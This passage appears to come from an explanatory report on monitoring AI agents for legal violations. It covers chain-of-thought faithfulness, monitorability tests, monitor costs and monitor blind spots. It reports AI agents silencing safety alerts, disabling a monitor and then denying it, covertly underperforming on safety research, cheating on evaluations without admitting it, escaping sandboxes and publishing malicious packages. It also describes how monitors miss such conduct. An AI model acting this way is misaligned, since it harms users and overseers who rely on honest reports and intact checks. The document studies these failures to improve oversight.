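Researchers usually detect unfaithful reasoning by adding a hint, such as "I think the answer is A", to a multiple-choice question and checking whether the model mentions it. If the model then picks A but its reasoning argues for A purely on the merits, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues recount that studies of this kind by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it. Bürger and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the test on a small 2025 model.

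Hint studies showed early on that a model's plausible explanation for its answer doesn't prove what caused the answer. But they are limited as evidence about serious misconduct, because the questions are usually easy enough for the model to reach an answer before it writes anything. Its written reasoning may therefore be a justification added afterwards. An agent carrying out a complicated fraud, by contrast, would need written reasoning to work out how to do it.

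Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a broader set of tests. Each one asks a monitor a question about what the agent did, and then compares the monitor's answer with an independently established one. OpenAI and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) both describe three types:

- An intervention test changes something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and asks whether the change influenced the answer. The researchers run the task with and without the change to measure its real effect. In the merger example, the equivalent question is whether the confidential email led to the share purchase.
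- A process test asks which steps the agent took. The researchers use tasks with few valid routes, such as a mathematics problem that can only be solved with certain theorems. A lawyer might similarly ask whether the agent checked the licence before it published the photograph.
- An outcome test asks about a property of the result, such as whether the agent's program cheats. The legal equivalent is whether a statement in the brochure was false.

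The outcome tests are scored by multiplying the share of violations the monitor catches by the share of lawful acts it correctly passes, then taking the square root. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and passes 40% of lawful acts scores 0.6. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it passes no lawful acts.

On these tests, monitors generally did better when the agent wrote more, and much better when they could read its reasoning than when they saw only its actions. OpenAI found the same general pattern when it ran the tests on GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

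The averages do not show an odd result from one set of health questions, called Patient Opinion. The planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but the model's chain of thought gave what OpenAI describes as an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers still acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did. On those questions, a monitor that focused on the private reasoning because it seemed more candid could have missed an admission in the reply to the user.

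### When the reasoning is necessary and still leaves out a cause

Monitors may not be able to rely on written reasoning even when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. In the medical study by Bürger and colleagues, the patient's sex influenced answers that the model could hardly ever reach without written reasoning, yet that reasoning almost never mentioned the influence. This suggests that unfaithful reasoning is not always a justification added afterwards.

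Bürger and colleagues argue that "necessary" is too crude a category, because a model may need its reasoning for the answer without needing it for the influence that a monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels:

- Level 0: the model could have given the answer without writing anything.
- Level 1: the model needed the written reasoning to reach the answer, but the influence might have entered separately. For example, a model might have to convert laboratory values in writing, and then take the patient's age into account in one silent step.
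- Level 2: the influence cannot be separated from the written reasoning, perhaps because it tilts many of the steps a little.
- Level 3: the model has to spend a run of consecutive steps mainly on that influence.

The researchers' score starts from their comparison of runs with and without an attribute. If p₁ and p₀ are the rates of right answers in the two cases, the smallest share of right answers that the attribute must have influenced is

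R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The score is the share of answers whose reasoning uses the attribute, divided by R and capped at 1. If R is 20%, meaning the attribute must have influenced at least 20% of the answers, and the reasoning uses it in 2%, the score is 0.1. Repeating a detail from the patient's record doesn't count as using it, since models often copy out the whole record at the start and ignore most of it later. An AI judge decided whether the reasoning used the attribute, and it agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time.

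The scores for sex and for an entry called "query on thyroxine" were close to zero on the thyroid cases. Sex and age also went largely unmentioned in a second set of medical cases with 48 possible conditions. The main model showed no statistically significant failure when inferring an athlete's sport from details such as height and host city.

A further experiment tested whether the two thyroid attributes had influenced the answer only at the end, after the reasoning was written. The researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute and found where the model settled on an answer. They then added the attribute to the prompt, kept the model's internal state for the reasoning fixed, and measured how far the answer moved. It moved by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore come through the written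 reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned the attribute. The patient's sex had changed which symptoms the model focused on, or how it interpreted them.

The study has limits that matter for a legal monitor. The models had at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the tasks were harmless. The method also finds only omissions, so a model that called every detail influential would get a perfect score.

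Bürger and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes monitorable once the influence itself requires enough consecutive steps. They think Emmons and colleagues' earlier test of the necessity argument, in which models struggled to evade monitors, very probably reached that level. If they are right, a monitor has a good chance of seeing a scheme that needs planning, such as a fraud with forged invoices and a false paper trail, but a poor chance of seeing a bias that tips a close decision about a loan or a job. Many of the decisions that companies hand to agents are close ones of this kind.

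### Models can now control what they write

Nobody intended the unfaithful reasoning in the medical study. A model that could deliberately control its written reasoning would be a different problem, and until recently models were very bad at this. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the first large test, released in March 2026 by researchers at several universities and OpenAI. The test gives a model a benchmark question and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as answering a question on genetics without using the word "chromosome". The more than 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 36.1% of the time, with most below 10%. They followed comparable instructions about their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. One model, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the word,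 then used it four more times.

OpenAI treated this as good news and said that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor, though it warned that this might not last. But about six months later, in September, OpenAI reported that Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Comparing chains of similar length is important because long ones are harder to control and Astra writes less.

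In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything but the question. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and it then answered correctly. A judge would have to rate that text as fully legible but give it no credit for coverage. But the question only required recalling a fact, and OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can fill its chain of thought with unrelated text when it needs the reasoning to solve the problem.

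It is unclear why Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The March study found that reinforcement learning cut models' control by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning. It has found that control rises together with the ability to do without written reasoning, which would make sense if text that a model doesn't need is easier to rearrange.

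AISI's tests gave similar results. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified parts of their reasoning when told to, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were explicitly told to omit reasoning, and has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

The ability to control the text is also different from the ability to evade a monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared twelve models on both and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the kind of monitoring test. Инк reports OpenAI's finding that, in some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, so the company treats control as an indirect sign of risk. But the trend has continued in the latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz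 quotes OpenAI as saying that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

A company that intends to break the law could try to hide this from a monitor by telling its agent to keep certain subjects out of its written reasoning, and an agent like Astra would probably comply. But the instruction would be in the transcript, and it would be strong evidence of a guilty purpose. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, the researchers deleted the agent's instructions to misbehave before the monitor saw the record, so the monitor's task was harder in this respect than reading a complete transcript. Fine-tuning the agent to omit those subjects would avoid this evidence, since a habit acquired in training leaves no instruction in the transcript.

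Developers could create such a habit by accident. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies not to train chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. The small-model experiments by Anwar and colleagues support this advice, because rewarding a model for looking honest to its monitor made the monitor much less reliable.

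### Poor work with no stated motive

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers began to notice that Astra was oddly unhelpful on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. A project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Astra's reasoning in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

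To check whether the pattern was real, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, the code in each pair was technically the same. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, which made one version look like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored essentially the same on both.

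OpenAI then removed runs from the comparison in stages, to see how much of the gap the written reasoning could account for:

| Runs left in the comparison | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expresses any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

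Searching for a stated decision to hold back would therefore have explained very little of the shortfall. Most of it came from runs that contained at most a passing doubt about whether the work was right. But doubt is common. IT之家 reports that in daily use by OpenAI employees, Astra expressed ethical doubt in 7.9% of its reasoning on safety work and 2.9% on capabilities work. Astra wrote that it would withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. A monitor that flagged every expression of doubt would stop about one safety task in thirteen, and the text of any one task would not show whether the doubt had affected the work.

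OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was holding back strategically, for example to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation, according to OpenAI, is excessive caution, and adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. But OpenAI can't rule out a motive that Astra never stated. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not established why.

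Suppose an agent did this to a paying client. The client might well have a claim for breach of contract whatever the motive, and a monitor could support it by comparing the work with what the agent was able to do. A fraud claim would require proof that the agent, or somebody behind it, knowingly misrepresented the work. That proof would be in the transcript for the 0.25% of requests in which Astra wrote down its decision. For most of the others, the only evidence would be a statistical pattern that OpenAI found by running matched tasks, and nobody could have seen it by reading a single transcript.

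Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reliably reveal the reasoning missing from its transcript. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on an AISI study of five leading models, each of which made 475 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated at least some of the time. When asked, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some wrote almost no reasoning for the step that broke the rules. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would count as cheating, then went ahead anyway. These last transcripts are much more useful to a legal monitor because they show that the agent considered the rule before breaking it.

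### Reasoning that argues towards a chosen act

Motivated reasoning starts from a preferred conclusion and looks for arguments to support it. In an AI agent, it produces a chain of thought that discusses the relevant rule, considers the alternatives and ends by approving what the agent was going to do anyway. The chain of thought has no visible gaps, and it may quote the rule accurately. O'Keefe and colleagues want people to be able to tell this kind of rationalisation apart from a good-faith effort to obey the law.

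Two incidents inside OpenAI look like examples. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), a researcher told an agent not to post anything in the company's Slack workspace while it collected material. The agent first concluded that this rule did not apply to automatic safety alerts, and a subagent agreed. The agent then reversed its view and used the rule as a reason to silence the alerts. In the other incident, Astra, an agent instructed never to disable a monitor, handed the work to a subagent with a weaker version of that instruction. Both agents read the weaker version as permission to disable the monitor. When the user asked Astra whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

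The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* quotes OpenAI's plan to test whether models tend to evade monitoring in particular and "exhibit motivated reasoning in order to do so". The agents may instead have failed to understand why the monitoring mattered. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

Both cases involve the kind of reasoning that a legal monitor would have to assess. The agent stretches an instruction beyond its natural meaning to authorise something that the person who gave it never intended. An agent given a password could similarly read "use my login to check the order" as permission to download the supplier's whole customer list. Each step in the reasoning may sound reasonable, particularly to a reader who has accepted the previous one.

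The full transcript does contain useful clues. In the Slack case, the agent had the right answer first and changed its mind later. If an agent reverses its view of a rule without learning any new facts, a monitor has good reason to distrust the later view. In Astra's case, a monitor could compare the instruction Astra received with the one it passed on. Both checks require reading the steps before the final justification, but neither requires knowing the agent's real motive.

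Monitors can still take an agent's account at face value. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents could complete coding tasks only by breaking a constraint. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra more often described the same workaround in ordinary programming terms. Partly for this reason, monitors did somewhat worse on Astra's short chains of thought. OpenAI says the wording is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment. In a separate sabotage test, a specialised monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions accepted Astra's description of a harmful step as permitted work.

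### Whether the monitor should see the agent's reasoning

If an agent's reasoning can persuade a monitor, one remedy is to withhold that reasoning. The monitor would use only the user's messages, the tool calls and the results to judge whether the action was lawful. It couldn't be swayed by an argument it never read, and it would have less text to process. A court does something similar when it applies an objective test and disregards what the defendant says about their motives.

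The case for showing monitors the reasoning starts with how developers train models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and usually shapes the reasoning only as far as it helps produce that answer. The reasoning may therefore reveal things that training has taught the model to keep out of its output, including an intention to misbehave. Engels and colleagues note that cheating on tasks and obeying malicious instructions hidden in documents are often apparent only in the chain of thought.

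Results on Astra support showing the monitor both the agent's reasoning and its actions. Monitors without the reasoning did worse on the general tests, and in OpenAI's newer sabotage tests, monitors that could see the actions did much better than those that saw only the reasoning. When a monitor tuned to catch as much as possible had the full record, Astra almost never completed the sabotage undetected. That monitor was allowed many false alarms, but the system OpenAI uses in practice has to rank its alerts, and Astra sometimes avoided the top priority level, which pages the security team.

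The advantage of reading the reasoning may be shrinking, since Astra's actions gave monitors more evidence than its predecessor's did and its reasoning gave them less. Reasoning can also confuse a monitor even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive it. In OpenAI's tests of whether an agent got consent before acting, the monitor missed two of GPT-5.6 Sol's violations because the model's long reasoning confused it about whether approval came before or after the code ran. In other cases, monitors wrongly accused GPT-5.6 Sol of cheating because its reasoning mentioned shortcuts it had tried and then undone. Timestamped tool calls would better show the order of events, and the final state of the files would better show whether a shortcut remained.

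These failures suggest using the reasoning for some purposes and not others. A deployer could have the monitor judge the actions and record a verdict before it reads the reasoning. If the reasoning contained a confession, the monitor could change its verdict from lawful to violation. If it contained a factual claim, such as "the user confirmed that we have advertising rights", the monitor would go back and look for the user's message. The monitor would accept an argument that a rule doesn't apply only if it checked the rule and agreed.

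Under that arrangement, the monitor would give little weight to the agent's own statement of an innocent purpose. But sometimes the disk really is full, and a monitor that discounts every innocent explanation will flag agents that were telling the truth. When violations are rare, most of its flags may be false already. It could reduce the number of false flags by looking for support outside the reasoning, such as a disk warning in the tool results and a choice of files that would free some space. Researchers would have to test whether this order of reading works better than giving the monitor everything at once, preferably on cases where the agent's explanation is sometimes true.

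### Which legal judgments suffer most

Misleading written reasoning matters least for rules with no mental element. A monitor can compare a photograph's licence with its use without reading the agent's reasoning, and a misleading sentence about the licence does no harm if the monitor checks the terms. Such reasoning matters only slightly more for objective tests of reasonableness, where it may lead the monitor to adopt the agent's view of the risk but isn't the main evidence.

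Rules about knowledge are in between. Written reasoning that shows the agent knew something is strong evidence. For OpenAI's system card, AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where the tempting targets were out of bounds. Astra often asked the user for permission to go further (81%), and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its raw reasoning showed that it recognised the messages were automated. A monitor that saw only the request, the reply and the attack might have concluded that Astra believed it had consent, but the reasoning rules that out. Astra also often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and if it believed that, it may not have expected to harm anyone.

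When the written reasoning shows no sign that the agent knew something, the monitor can still check what the agent had read, but it has no similar evidence of the agent's purpose. Two agents could have identical transcripts up to the moment they deleted the emails, and give identical explanations, even though only one of them deleted the emails because of the investigators' letter. The same problem arises with other rules that depend on why somebody made a decision, such as laws against refusing an applicant a job because of their sex.

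Investigators would have to do more than read the transcript to find an agent's real reasoning. To find out why its agents interfered with monitoring, OpenAI plans to build matched pairs of tasks, rerun the agents repeatedly from the same point, and examine their internal activity. An employer could use the first two methods to test a recruitment agent, changing only the applicant's sex between repeated runs and counting the rejections. The resulting rate would be better evidence in a claim about how the agent treats women in general than in one woman's case.

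## The cost and difficulty of reading long transcripts

An employer can afford to rerun a recruitment agent hundreds of times for a lawsuit, but not for every decision the agent makes. Everyday monitoring has to rely mostly on reading, which can also be expensive. Suppose a run has 500 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens of tool results, messages and reasoning. The finished transcript is 1 million tokens long, or about 750,000 English words. A monitor that reads it once at the end processes 1 million tokens. If the monitor instead rereads everything before each action, it processes 2,000 tokens at step 1, 4,000 at step 2 and so on, which adds up to

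2,000 × (500 × 501) / 2 = 250.5 million tokens.

Doubling the length of a run doubles the amount of text a monitor has to read if it reads the transcript once at the end, but roughly quadruples it if the monitor rereads the transcript so far before every action.

### What caching saves, and for whom

Nearly all of those 250.5 million tokens are repeats, because a monitor at step 400 has already read the previous 399 steps. *What is Prompt Caching, Anyway?* explains how providers avoid processing them again. A server normally discards a model's KV cache once the response is finished. With prompt caching, the server keeps it, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model processes only what comes after. Changing one token makes everything stored after it unusable, because the stored values at each position depend on all the earlier tokens.

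Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens. Storing tokens in a cache that lasts five minutes costs $5 per million, and reading them back costs $0.20. Work that can wait goes through a batch service at half price. At those rates, Opus 5.5 could read the example run for the following input costs:

| When the monitor reads the transcript | Tokens processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
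| Once afterwards, in a batch | 1 million | $2 |
| Once afterwards, immediately | 1 million | $4 |
| Every tenth step, with caching | 25.5 million | $10 |
| Every step, with caching | 250.5 million | $55 |
| Every step, without caching | 250.5 million | $1,002 |

Writing 500 verdicts of 200 tokens each would add $2. If the agent waits ten minutes for a tool, the five-minute cache expires, and rebuilding it at step 400 costs about $4. By comparison, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read the transcript once.

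The agent already benefits from caching because it rereads its own history at every step. The company Requesty found in April 2026 that 77% of the input tokens sent to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface came from a cache, according to *What is Prompt Caching, Anyway?*. Suppose the agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If the agent writes a quarter of the transcript, and storing tokens in the cache carries Anthropic's usual 25% surcharge, the run costs about $70. An Opus monitor that checks every step adds nearly 80% to that cost, while one that reads the run once at the end adds about 6%.

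The Opus monitor can't use the agent's cache, because the stored numbers depend on the agent's weights. It has to process the whole transcript itself and pay for its own cache. A second copy of Fable 5.2 could use the agent's cache and, while the cache lasted, read the finished run for about 20 cents instead of $8. This works only if the monitor's question comes after the transcript, because instructions placed first would change the start of the text and make the cache unusable. A copy of the agent is therefore the cheapest monitor, but it is also the most likely to share the agent's faults.

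### Before the action or after it

A monitor that judges actions in advance makes the agent wait. If each of the 500 checks took five seconds, they would add about 42 minutes to the run. That hardly matters for an agent working overnight. In four incidents Anthropic has assessed, its models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, in runs that involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. A five-second wait matters much more for an agent trading in a fast market.

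Deployers can reduce the waiting by checking only some actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a separate agent reviews only the actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stops to ask the user in the other three.

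The sandbox boundary is a sensible place to check for security risks, but it is less suitable for legal ones. An agent that writes a false safety claim in a brochure is only editing a file inside the sandbox, so the check would not apply. A legal monitor might catch the claim later, when the agent sends the brochure to a printer, but it would have to open the file and compare the claim with what the agent had read.

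A monitor can also work alongside the agent without delaying it, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. NDTV Profit reports that such alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes.

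OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in through its strengthened system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point in the replay. The test used a known incident, and OpenAI had improved the system because of that incident. A 30-minute delay is short enough to interrupt an attack that takes more than a day, but far too long to stop a share purchase or a bank transfer, which may be complete within seconds. A legal monitor would have to hold such actions until it had judged them.

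Reviewing a run afterwards costs less and lets the monitor use later evidence, but violations can go unnoticed for a long time. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a company system that reviewed sessions only after they had ended. In the AISI incident, the agents' unauthorised actions began on 25 July 2026. Staff found out on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during an evaluation. Anthropic discovered one of the incidents it assessed, from January 2026, more than half a year after it happened. A discovery that late can still lead to an apology, compensation or a report to the authorities.

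### Reading only the recent steps

Reading only the end of the transcript can cost more than reading all of it. A monitor that always reads the last 50 steps starts at a different step each time, so it can't use an ordinary cache. On the example run, it would process about 48 million tokens at full price and cost $190, more than three times the cost of reading everything with caching. A ten-step window would cost about $40.

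A deployer can reduce this problem by dropping old steps in large blocks, so that the start of the text changes less often. Better software may also help. Cabral (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, tested a method that reuses the cache for unchanged text after an edit. It cut the computation needed to process a prompt by up to 15% per request, with no measurable change in accuracy.

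A short window can also leave out the fact that makes an action illegal, such as the confidential email at step 12 of the merger example. OpenAI's system could have a similar problem if someone used it for legal judgments. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), explains that the reviewing model has the same context the monitored agent had when it acted, while the investigating agent can read the whole history. This division is sensible when bad behaviour looks suspicious at the time, but if compaction had removed the merger email, the reviewing model would have no reason to flag the share purchase, and the investigating agent would never open the case.

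Long runs have caused gaps in monitoring. According to Diario TI, METR and Redwood Research tested the version of OpenAI's monitor in use until 21 July 2026. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor did not review compaction events. It also started only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could put off a review indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI has said it has fixed most of the weaknesses.

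NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its most sensitive activity at least every 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November, monitoring covered every internal deployment that uses tools. Customer activity is harder to monitor because OpenAI has promised some customers that it will not retain their data. Diario TI notes that this can limit the context available to the monitor.

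### Summaries and searches

A monitor could take notes as it reads and consult those instead of the full transcript. But the notes, like an agent's own memory notes, may leave out qualifications. If "Advertising use permitted in Britain until 30 June" becomes "has advertising rights", a July campaign in France would look lawful.

How a model condenses its history can greatly affect its performance. Cabral compared software that summarises automatically when the context window fills with a method that lets the model decide when to condense and what to keep. On a document research test with a 32,000-token limit, GPT 6.1 scored 21% with automatic summaries and 56% when it managed its own context. The Kimi model also improved while using up to 41% fewer input tokens. Models varied widely in how often and how heavily they condensed their history.

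Cabral tested agents doing their own work, and choosing what to keep is harder for a legal monitor. An agent answering a question can search for what the question requires, but a monitor at step 12 may have no reason to keep a company's name from an email, because the agent won't buy shares until step 400. The monitor could list every confidential document, licence condition and grant of permission, with the step where each appeared, and return to the original text when one became relevant. Such a list would be much safer than a general summary, but would still miss kinds of facts that nobody thought to include.

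A monitor that can search the full log doesn't have to decide in advance what to keep. If an agent is about to buy shares in a company, the monitor can search for the company's name. But a relevant email might call the deal "Project Falcon" and name the company only in an attachment. Searches are even less reliable for showing that something never happened. A search for "consent" may find nothing even though the customer agreed by writing "yes, go ahead".

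Anthropic's investigation shows the trade-off between speed and completeness. Anthropic had about 141,000 transcripts to examine and wanted to disclose its findings quickly, so it used AI agents to search them. It began the review on 23 July 2026 and had identified three incidents by the next day. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found this set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR.

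### A cheap check followed by a careful one

Anthropic then widened its review to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The wider review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

AISI's review was much smaller. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that after the July incident, the institute scanned around 40,000 past evaluation transcripts, containing close to 4 million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed. That is about 100 messages per transcript. If each message were 2,000 tokens long, Opus 5.5 could read them all for about $16,000 at the batch price. Reading 481 million transcripts of that length would cost about $190 million, compared with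 under $4 million for the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed. The real transcripts may have been much shorter or longer, but the difference in cost explains why Anthropic needed a cheap scan first.

The cheap scan worked because its target left recognisable signs. Copyright infringement might leave similar signs, such as image files from outside the company. Insider trading might too, because it involves a trade, and a filter can select every run that includes one. Fraud is harder to find, because a false statement may look the same as a true one until the monitor compares it with something else in the transcript.

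A careful second check can remove false alarms, but it can't recover violations that the lighter first check missed. If the first check flags 90% of violations and the second recognises 90% of those, the system catches 81%. OpenAI's random sample of unflagged activity makes up for only part of this loss. OpenAI estimates that, even with a lighter first check, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

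### Finding the decisive step

A monitor can miss the relevant part of a transcript even when the whole transcript fits in its context window. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested automated methods on logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents that had failed at their tasks. People had marked which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step it made the decisive error. The best score was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for finding the right step. Going through the log step by step found the error more often than reading it all at once, but named the right agent less often.

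*TRAIL* (Deshpande et al., 2025), a second benchmark, tested how well models could locate and classify errors in 148 agent records. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores don't show what a current monitor can do. But the gap between naming an agent and finding the step matters in law, because the order of events can decide a case. A monitor that correctly flags a share purchase still has to establish that the agent read the email before it placed the order.

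A legal monitor often has an easier starting point than the models in those tests, because it starts with a specific action to judge and can work backwards. For a proposed payment, it can look for who authorised the payment and what the agent told the recipient. Omissions, such as failing to warn a customer, are harder because no single step stands out.

A monitor also has more chances to make a mistake in a longer transcript. Suppose it checks every action and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. If its errors are independent, a lawful run of 500 steps has only a 0.7% chance of avoiding a flag (0.99⁵⁰⁰). For 95% of such runs to avoid one, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one lawful action in 10,000. In practice, errors tend to cluster because a monitor that misreads a licence once will probably misread it again, so more lawful runs would avoid a flag than calculated here.

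False alarms already limit how quickly staff at OpenAI respond to alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from OpenAI's frontier training runs can page staff at any hour. Other alerts are limited to working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic.

### When more context makes the monitor worse

Anthropic tested how its monitors would have responded if they had been running during three of its incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

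A monitor designed to review transcripts after the event flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led it to classify the activity as permitted. This supports having a monitor judge the actions before it reads the agent's explanation, though the result comes from one monitor on one run. Anthropic removed a particular kind of text that happened to be misleading, so the result isn't evidence that length alone caused the failure.

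In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the reasoning had the opposite effect. Anthropic thinks the monitor probably caught this incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the user's messages, tool calls or results, perhaps because the harm was hard to see from them. Always hiding the reasoning would therefore have helped the monitor with the other incident but probably caused it to miss this one.

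Background about the task can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier, which checks proposed actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7 in another incident, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary security exercise, and Anthropic had told the classifier not to block the intended activities of such exercises. A legal monitor could make a similar mistake if it read in an early message that the company's lawyers had approved a whole project and then treated every later action as approved.

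Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the model's incident without the preceding steps. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise signs of a real system. The earlier steps had apparently made the agent more willing to explain those signs away. A monitor could use the same method to judge a suspicious result without that influence, but it would still need the full transcript to recognise facts that matter only in combination. For example, "Project Falcon closes on the 14th" looks harmless unless the monitor connects the project with the company whose shares the agent is about to buy.

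## Monitors that are less capable than the agent

A monitor needs ability as well as the right text to connect "Project Falcon" with a share purchase. A deployer could use a second copy of the agent, which can follow the agent's inferences because it has the same weights, but those weights may also contain whatever fault caused the agent's error. A trusted monitor, usually an older or weaker model, is less likely to share the fault but more likely to miss what the agent noticed.

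Suppose an agent works out from calendar entries, flight bookings and a bank's invoice that two companies are about to merge, then buys shares in one of them. A copy of the agent acting as its monitor would probably work out the merger too. But if training has taught the agent, wrongly, that a conclusion it pieced together can never be inside information, the copy will believe this too and approve the purchase. An older model that understands the law better may never realise that the companies are about to merge.

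A copy of the agent used as a monitor has no information gap, in the terms of Anwar and colleagues, though it can still apply the legal test wrongly. They use the absence of this gap to explain why Stickland and Korbak found that the best monitor for a model trained to hide messages in its chain of thought was the model itself. The copy's advantage should therefore be largest when other models can't read the agent's reasoning, and much smaller when the agent writes plain English.

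### Models that make the same mistakes

A second opinion is useful only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models go wrong together. For yes-or-no verdicts, their score comes down to

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. A score of 0 means unrelated mistakes, and 1 means that the models always agree.

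Suppose an agent and a monitor each judge 95% of actions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of actions, and the monitor catches 95% of the agent's mistakes. If their mistakes overlap enough that κ is 0.5, they agree on 95.25% of actions, and the monitor catches only 47.5% of the agent's mistakes, although it is just as accurate.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without giving the judges an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Some of the correlation arises because capable judges resemble capable models, but each judge's correlation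 was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

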